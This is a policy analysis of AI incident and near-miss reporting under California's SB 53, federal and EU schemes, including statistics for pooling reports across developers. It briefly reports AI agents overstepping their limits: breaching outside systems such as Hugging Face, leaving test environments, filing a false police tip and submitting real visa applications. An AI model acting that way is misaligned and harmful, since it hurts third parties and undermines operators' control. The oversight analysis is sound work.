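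The next table applies OpenAI's definition and the federal agencies' definition of a control incident to the five cases. The federal definition covers significant actions that an AI takes without instruction and that compromise an operator's limits on it.

| Incident | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposal | Federal control incident (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Yes | Yes |
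| Medicare portal | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini test | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| Police tip | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Visa applications | Probably not | No | Yes |

OpenAI's definition would cover the events most likely to expose secrets, including both of OpenAI's own incidents. It would leave out Anthropic's two, because Claude used public web forms. But an agent that can file a false murder tip could waste police time or direct suspicion at an innocent person without any confidential information. It is unclear whether the federal definition covers the Gemini case, because the operator had told the model to break into other websites.

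California may go further than OpenAI asked. On 18 November, the governor's announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended expanding incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations do not change SB 53, and the announcement does not settle whether near misses would count. Australia's government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age.

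Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has called immediate disclosure "not optional", but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that had not become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator without setting binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

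Placing an evaluator inside the company and making the developer liable could affect reporting in opposing ways. The evaluator might notice an incident that the developer had missed or preferred not to mention, so staying silent would be riskier. Liability would give the developer more to lose if an incident came to light, and so more reason to stay silent. The evaluator's effect would probably be stronger for incidents in testing, where the evaluator can see the logs, than for harm after a model's release.

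### The case for near misses and the objections

The best evidence for reporting near misses comes from the months before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents had shown the underlying behaviour since May, and Axios reports that the company saw warning signs weeks before the attack. A report in June could have led an authority to ask what monitoring OpenAI had in place, and could have warned other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches by their own models within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

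This argument holds only if staff would have recognised the early behaviour as a near miss. Agents do many odd things in training, and the ones that mattered are easier to pick out after the breach. A duty to report near misses would also have achieved little if the recipient had not acted on the report.

One objection is that reports could expose weaknesses. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October account, partly at their request and partly to avoid revealing flaws in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case as a result. Confidential reports to an authority would not be published, but a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. An authority could ask developers to send technical details only to the affected organisation until it has fixed the flaws. The first report would then need to identify only the organisation, the model and the kind of failure.

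Another objection is that tougher rules favour the largest companies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Darren Kimura, a chief executive who doubts that OpenAI's competitors could absorb the costs as easily. OpenAI wrote that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

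These costs are mostly for security and monitoring, though, and reporting costs much less. If a developer filed 17 incident reports a year, and each took the 84 hours that US nuclear regulators allow for a prompt notice and a full written report, reporting would take about 1,400 hours a year, which is less than one full-time employee's work. A company that can afford to train a model above California's threshold can afford to pay that employee. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty, and a legislature could address it by scaling that duty to the number of agent runs.

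### How many reports a wider duty would bring

The remaining worry is the volume of reports. Nobody has a reliable count of AI near misses, but Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests gives a starting point. It scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one per 120 million. If six developers each carried out 2 billion agent runs a year and had incidents at the same rate, they would have about 100 a year in total.

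That figure could easily be much too high or too low. With only four incidents, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 25 to 250. All four came from one partner's tests, so they may share a single cause, and ordinary runs may be less risky than cybersecurity tests. But the review did not pick up events like the visa applications, which Anthropic reported later. California's governor refers to "dozens" of recent breakouts, which suggests that 100 a year is at least the right order of magnitude.

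The next table adds two assumptions. There are ten near misses for every incident, and an official spends three hours on each report.

| Duty to report | Reports a year | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| State laws as they stand | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Breaches of outside systems, including in tests | 100 | 300 |
| The same, plus near misses | 1,100 | 3,300 |
| The same, with nine false alarms for every real event | 11,000 | 33,000 |

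Two full-time officials could handle 1,100 reports. The number of reports in the last row would require about 20 officials and approach the 17,686 expedited reports a year that the FDA's cancer office used to receive, most of which were uninformative. The evidence threshold therefore affects the workload as much as the decision to include near misses does. A duty to report near misses looks manageable if it requires a reasonable belief that one occurred, but not if it extends to every suspicious alert from a training run.

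Developers need not report every near miss separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. It proposes that developers log all incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A law could similarly require individual reports of breaches and a quarterly summary of near misses. With six developers, the authority would receive about 100 reports and 24 summaries a year, and could ask for the full log behind any entry that worried it.

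Someone would still have to decide which entries deserve attention. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A severity scale based only on damage would have placed the first visa application near the bottom. A better scale would also account for whether the same failure could happen again and whether it could do more harm in a different setting.

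## Combining reports from several developers

A developer that has two similar incidents in a year may reasonably treat both as flukes. But other developers may have had similar ones, because AI companies train their models in similar ways and sometimes hire the same outside testers. Analysing several developers' reports together can reveal a shared flaw sooner, but only if developers report most of their incidents and false reports are not too common.

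### Detecting a flaw that five developers share

Suppose a flaw causes an average of 0.6 incidents per developer per quarter, and an analyst reviews a type of failure whenever three reports of it arrive in one quarter. If the incidents happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is

P(k) = e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>k</sup>/k!

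In any quarter, one developer has a 55 per cent chance of no incidents, a 33 per cent chance of one, a 10 per cent chance of two and a 2 per cent chance of three or more, which would trigger a review. If five developers pool their reports, the average rises to 3 incidents a quarter and the chance of a review rises to 58 per cent.

| Reports counted | Average per quarter | Chance of a review in one quarter | Chance of a review within a year |
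|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, all incidents reported | 0.6 | 2% | 9% |
| Five developers, all incidents reported | 3 | 58% | 97% |
| Five developers, 30% of incidents reported | 0.9 | 6% | 23% |

Underreporting removes most of the benefit of combining reports. At a reporting rate of 30 per cent, five developers together supply 0.9 reports a quarter, not many more than one developer could find in its own complete records. Either doubling that rate or recruiting five more developers that also report 30 per cent would raise the chance of a review in a given quarter to 27 per cent.

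The pool will also contain false reports. If these average two a quarter, three or more will arrive by chance in 32 per cent of quarters, even when there is no flaw. The analyst can require more reports before starting a review, but will then miss more real flaws.

| Reports needed for a review | No flaw, only false reports | Flaw, all incidents reported | Flaw, 30% of incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
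| 3 | 32% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 14% | 73% | 33% |
| 5 | 5% | 56% | 17% |

If a review takes an analyst two days, a needless one about every nine months wastes little time, and three reports is the best of these triggers. If each review means sending investigators to five companies, a trigger of more than three reports may be better.

Pooling helps much less when only one developer has the flaw. It would mix that developer's 0.6 incidents a quarter with everyone's false reports, and the analyst would start a review in 48 per cent of quarters instead of 32 per cent.

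Analysts can learn more by reading the reports than by only counting them. Hoefer points out that a body of reports can also show which safeguards tend to catch a failure and which alarming events in tests rarely lead to harm.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators have analysed pooled reports for decades. A drug on sale has no placebo group to compare it with, as it would within a trial, so analysts compare its reports with those for every other drug in the database. Suppose the database holds these reports about an invented new drug:

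| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 480 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* is

ROR = (a/b)/(c/d) = ad/bc = (20 × 99,000)/(480 × 1,000) = 4.1.

The odds that a report concerns liver failure are therefore about four times as high for the new drug as for the others. To see whether chance could explain this, analysts calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by

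e<sup>1.96√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)</sup> = 1.57.

The interval runs from 2.6 to 6.5. A common rule flags a drug and a reaction for review when there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this pair would qualify. A medical reviewer would use the flag to decide to read these 20 reports first, but it does not show that the drug damages the liver.

An AI authority could build the same table with models instead of drugs and failure types instead of reactions, but it would need many reports. Suppose it has 100. Twenty concern one model, and three of those describe an agent that left its test environment. Of the 80 reports on other models, four describe the same failure. The odds ratio is 3.4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 16, so the model could be slightly better than the others or far worse. The authority would learn more by reading all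 seven reports. The ratio would become useful if a duty to report near misses brought in a thousand or more reports a year.

### Duplicates, missing usage figures and publicity

*Duplicates* can create a false signal. Suppose the 20 reports of liver failure concern only five patients, each reported separately by the patient, a doctor, the manufacturer and a lawyer. Removing the duplicates reduces *a* to 5 and the ratio to about 1.

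AI incidents are also often reported more than once. The AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The database's editors group the reports by incident, but an analyst who treated each report as a separate incident would count more than four times as many. Official reports could have the same problem. If both OpenAI and Hugging Face had to report the July breach, the combined data would include it twice.

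*Missing usage figures* cause a different error, because the odds ratio compares the mix of reports, not the rate of harm. A drug that doubled the risk of every reaction would have a ratio of about 1 for each reaction, so an analyst would flag none of them. To find such a drug, the analyst needs to know how many people took it.

For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how much the system is used. Abraham and colleagues could calculate incident rates for self-driving cars because California requires companies to report the miles they test. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, they had to estimate use from the "stars", or likes, that eight popular programs had received on GitHub, a site for sharing code, giving older stars less weight. But people can star a program without using it, and one user may produce thousands of deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues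 conclude that no statistical model of this kind is enough by itself to determine risk. They propose that panels of experts use the models to judge whether a type of incident is, for example, rare or rapidly spreading.

*Publicity* can make a harmless product look dangerous, because people who read about a side effect start to report it. It can also hide a real hazard. Suppose a newspaper reports that the new drug causes hair loss, and 1,500 people then report hair loss. Those reports raise *b* from 480 to 1,980, and the ratio for liver failure drops from 4.1 to exactly 1, although the number of liver failure reports hasn't changed. Analysts can correct for this by leaving out reports of the publicised reaction or by using only reports from before the story.

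A surge in reports can also consist of old events. In the AI Incident Database's records on self-driving cars, the average delay between an event and a report was 170 days. A pooled database should therefore record the dates of both the event and the report, and analysts should count incidents by the date of the event.

### Why the candid developer looks dangerous

The distortions described so far would arise even if every developer applied the same reporting rule identically. But one developer may report on suspicion and another only when it is nearly sure. In an invented example, developer X reports most of its incidents and developer Y reports one in ten.

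| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in the year | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Real incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Real incidents per billion runs | 20 | 40 |
| Reports | 32 | 4 |
| Reports per billion runs | 16 | 4 |
| Reports made with over 50% confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Those reports per billion runs | 2 | 4 |

Y's agents are twice as likely as X's to cause an incident, but X files eight times as many reports. Dividing each developer's report count by usage helps only a little, since X still appears four times as dangerous as Y. If customers or journalists saw these figures, X would have a good reason to report less next year.

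Recording the developer's confidence in each report solves the problem in this example. When the analyst counts only the reports that a developer considered more likely than not to be real, Y's rate is correctly shown as twice X's. X's other 28 reports stay in the pool and may help reveal a pattern. The comparison depends on the two companies judging evidence in roughly the same way and monitoring their agents equally closely. If Y hardly looks for incidents, no field on a form will correct for that, and the authority will need to audit Y's logs.

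Common definitions matter as much as common thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), gives an example from two developers' research. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions. The two ideas overlap, but one figure is a share of weekly users and the other is a share of interactions, so nobody can add them together or use them to tell which product is safer. Banks had to agree on categories of loss before regulators could compare one bank with another, and AI developers would have to do the same.

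A shared identifier for each event would deal with most duplicates. Models need identifiers too, because many companies sell the same model under their own product names. If a customer has modified the model, the report should identify both the modified version and the original, since the flaw could be in either.

Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that disclosures will be unreliable until there are standards for incident reports and post-incident analysis. An authority could start with a partial standard that covers the failure type, the model, the event date, the number of runs and the reporter's confidence, then add fields as analysts need them.

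### When companies summarise before anyone reads the cases

A regulator that expects thousands of similar reports may be tempted to ask for totals instead. From the late 1990s until 2019, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems rather than file a public report on each one.

In 2019 the news service Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into these summaries since 2016. In 2016, companies publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers but put nearly 10,000 malfunctions in the summaries, so a surgeon searching the public database would have found fewer than 1 per cent of that year's reports. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the data. Under a newer scheme, makers of many devices can still combine similar malfunctions in a quarterly summary, but the summaries are public,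 and deaths and serious injuries need individual reports.

Publishing the summaries solves only part of the problem, because the manufacturer still decides which malfunctions are alike before anyone else reads about them. Suppose a company reports that 60 of its infusion pumps stopped unexpectedly in a quarter, about the usual number. Worn batteries caused 45 of the stoppages, and a new software update caused 15. The total looks normal, so nobody asks about it, and the regulator can't separate the two groups from the total alone.

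Quarterly summaries of AI near misses would carry the same risk. A developer could avoid it by sending a spreadsheet with one row for each event, including the model version, the tools the agent had and what it did. Software can fill in most of those columns, so this would take little more work than sending a total. An analyst could then regroup the events when a new explanation emerged.

### Who could pool AI reports

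Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents or plan to.

| Body | What it receives | From whom | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Frontier developers; members of the public can also report incidents | Incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies; an anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
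| EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and of some high-risk systems | Some reports to national authorities; no duty to publish |
| US federal channel | Control incidents and near misses | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Not settled |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | Member companies that signed its agreement | Information to the other signatories |
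| AI Incident Database | Mostly incidents covered by the media | Members of the public and editors | Everything it publishes is open to all |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | Serious incidents and near misses in agreed categories | Participating countries | Information to other participants, on terms not yet agreed |

California has the clearest rules on what happens to a report. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Before sharing a report, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The statute does not list other developers as recipients, so they would have to learn about an incident from the annual summary that goes to the legislature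 and the governor.

California could also receive fewer reports. The statute lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers can then comply by meeting the federal standards instead, even if these don't require a report to California. If the office designated one without arranging to receive copies of the reports, its annual summary could leave out most of the industry. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 would probably not qualify because they set no deadline.

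The EU AI Office can legally demand reports, but GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. The office could still publish what it learns in general terms, as long as it protects trade secrets.

The US federal channel has the widest scope on paper because it includes near misses, but its legal force is much less clear. The Super Intelligence Force demanded disclosure in a statement first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the Force called disclosure a national security obligation but did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement. What the agencies would do with the reports is also unclear. NIST held a workshop on incident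 management with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers the most direct way for engineers at different companies to share information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the members that signed its information-sharing agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes three categories of information: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that submits real visa applications by mistake fits none of these neatly, though a company could treat the underlying fault as a safety flaw. The institute found it unclear how the agreement works in detail,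 and found no public evidence that xAI shared such information with other companies. The public also has no way to check whether companies use this voluntary agreement.

Anyone can read a public incident database, and a developer can't keep out an incident that the press has covered. But these databases overrepresent famous incidents, contain few minor ones, and can't include any that nobody outside the company knows about.

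On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international AI incident-reporting pilot at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on common categories, decide what information to share and exchange it securely. Wong noted that businesses and governments that use AI also come across serious failures and near misses that no current rule requires them to report. Including their reports would add a source of information that developers do not control.

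Many countries would have little to exchange at first. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A pilot could begin with those countries and give the others a form to copy.

None of these bodies yet combines a legal duty to report near misses with a reliable way to get the lessons to engineers. The easiest improvement would be for the official recipients to use the same categories and event numbers. They could then merge their records later, even if they can't agree now on who should hold them.

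### Whether anonymity can work among a few companies

California's summary must be anonymised, and developers may insist on the same protection elsewhere. Anonymity is difficult to provide when there are so few developers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six US companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. If a summary covered these six, a reader with no other information would have a one in six chance of guessing which company had a particular incident.

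Each detail in a summary makes it easier to guess which company was responsible. If the summary mentions that an outside firm was running the test, and only three of the six companies use such a firm, the chance of guessing correctly rises to one in three. A rival among those three that knows it was not responsible has only two candidates left. Employees who change jobs may already know which company it was.

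Totals can also reveal an individual company's figures. If only two developers filed reports and the summary gives the total as seven, a developer that filed five knows the other filed two. To prevent this, statistical agencies often withhold any figure that covers fewer than three companies.

If California had received a report on every incident of 2026 and applied that rule, its office could have written that models from at least three developers had entered outside computer systems during tests or research, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had such incidents. It would have had to leave out the misuse of public web forms, since only Anthropic is known to have had that problem. An engineer could not have learned from the published sentence why the models entered those systems or which control might have stopped them.

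Under the present law, the summary may contain even less information, because so few incidents qualify. If an incident kills someone, news reports will probably name the developer, so removing the name from the summary would not protect anyone.

Anonymity is therefore a poor basis for sharing detailed lessons among frontier developers, though it works for pilots, who file thousands of reports a month. Restricting who can read the reports would be more practical than hiding who wrote them. Named engineers at each company could read full accounts under a confidentiality agreement, while a public version described the failure and the repair without the date, the victim or the product. Companies might still recognise each other, but the agreement could forbid them to use what they learned in marketing or lawsuits. Regulators would need to take part, because competitors could also use a private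 exchange to keep problems quiet.

### Acting on many small events

Even a complete pool of reports is of little use if the law provides no way to combine related incidents, a gap that Gomez and colleagues found in the California and EU rules. One of their examples is the fake sexual images that people made with the AI model Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-point severity scale, one such image might score 2 or 3, while millions of them together would score 4 or 5.

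EU rules already require financial firms to do this kind of addition. A firm must assess computer incidents that share a root cause as a group. One criterion for a major incident is an effect on more than 100,000 clients. If the same faulty update caused three failures that each affected 40,000 different clients, the group would pass that limit even though no single failure would.

Gomez and colleagues built a similar step into an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Applying the test to ten incidents, they escalated five, marked two for an alert and discarded three. The fake images and the psychological harm to chatbot users qualified for escalation only as groups, because the individual cases were too mild. The test worked less well for an alleged plot involving ricin, a poison, which was discarded even though the paper describes it as a near miss.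 The results come from only ten cases that the researchers chose themselves, so they illustrate how the test works but don't show how often it would be right.

Grouping by root cause is hard in practice because a developer often doesn't know the cause of a small event and has little reason to investigate it. An analyst could first group events with the same visible failure, such as an agent that used a live website instead of a test copy, and ask for the cause after receiving three. The financial rule also groups events only within one firm. If five AI developers each had two such events, none would have enough to report, and only a body that received all ten could group them.

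Some harms, such as distress among chatbot users, do not occur as separate events. A rule that treated this distress as an incident would always be triggered, but ignoring it would miss a serious harm. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set a tolerance for such harms, as banks do for fraud losses. Developers would track the rate of harm and report when it rises abnormally, or when the harm becomes more severe or affects different people.

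Someone has to decide how large a rise is tolerable, because statistics alone can't determine it. If cases occurred independently, random variation would usually change a weekly total of 500,000 by less than 1,500. A rise of 5,000, or 1 per cent, would almost certainly be real, but a regulator might not want a report every time the rate changed by that much.

The choice of baseline also affects which increases are reported. If a developer compares each week with the one before and reports only rises of at least 10 per cent, the rate could grow by 1 per cent a week and be 68 per cent higher after a year without triggering a report. A fixed baseline would catch this. The rule would also need an upper limit on the rate itself, since a product that had been harmful from its first day would never show an abnormal rise.

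### Open models and smaller developers

All the official schemes depend mainly on developers of the most capable models, and they assume that developers can see what their models do. But anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computer, and the developer has no logs of those runs. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that host, adapt and deploy a model.

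The compute thresholds also leave out many risky systems. Matias and Zhang recount that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. An agent's capabilities depend on its tools and permissions as well as on the amount of computation used to train its model. Matias and Zhang would define the risk by autonomy, tool use and where the system is deployed.

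California's legislature recognised part of this gap in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), accepting that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may need further legislation. Reports on such models are voluntary for now. In November 2026 the Governor of California recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting companies set their own. These standards could eventually extend to smaller firms.

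There are good reasons not to apply the frontier rules to everyone. A start-up with ten employees can't staff a reporting office, and a volunteer who publishes a small model may have no idea who uses it. If every business that ran an agent had to report each odd action, the authority would receive far more reports than it could read. A shorter form, limited to events that affected someone outside the business, would be more reasonable. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A hosting company could, for instance, add a report button that attaches the model's identifier and the relevant logs.

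Pooling would matter most for these systems. Suppose a flaw in an open model causes three incidents a quarter among 300 businesses that run it. Each business has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one that quarter, so hardly any will see a second and recognise a pattern. If the businesses reported every incident, an analyst would have a 58 per cent chance of starting a review, the same as with the five frontier developers. If they reported 30 per cent, the chance would be 6 per cent. Most of these businesses currently have no duty to report anything.
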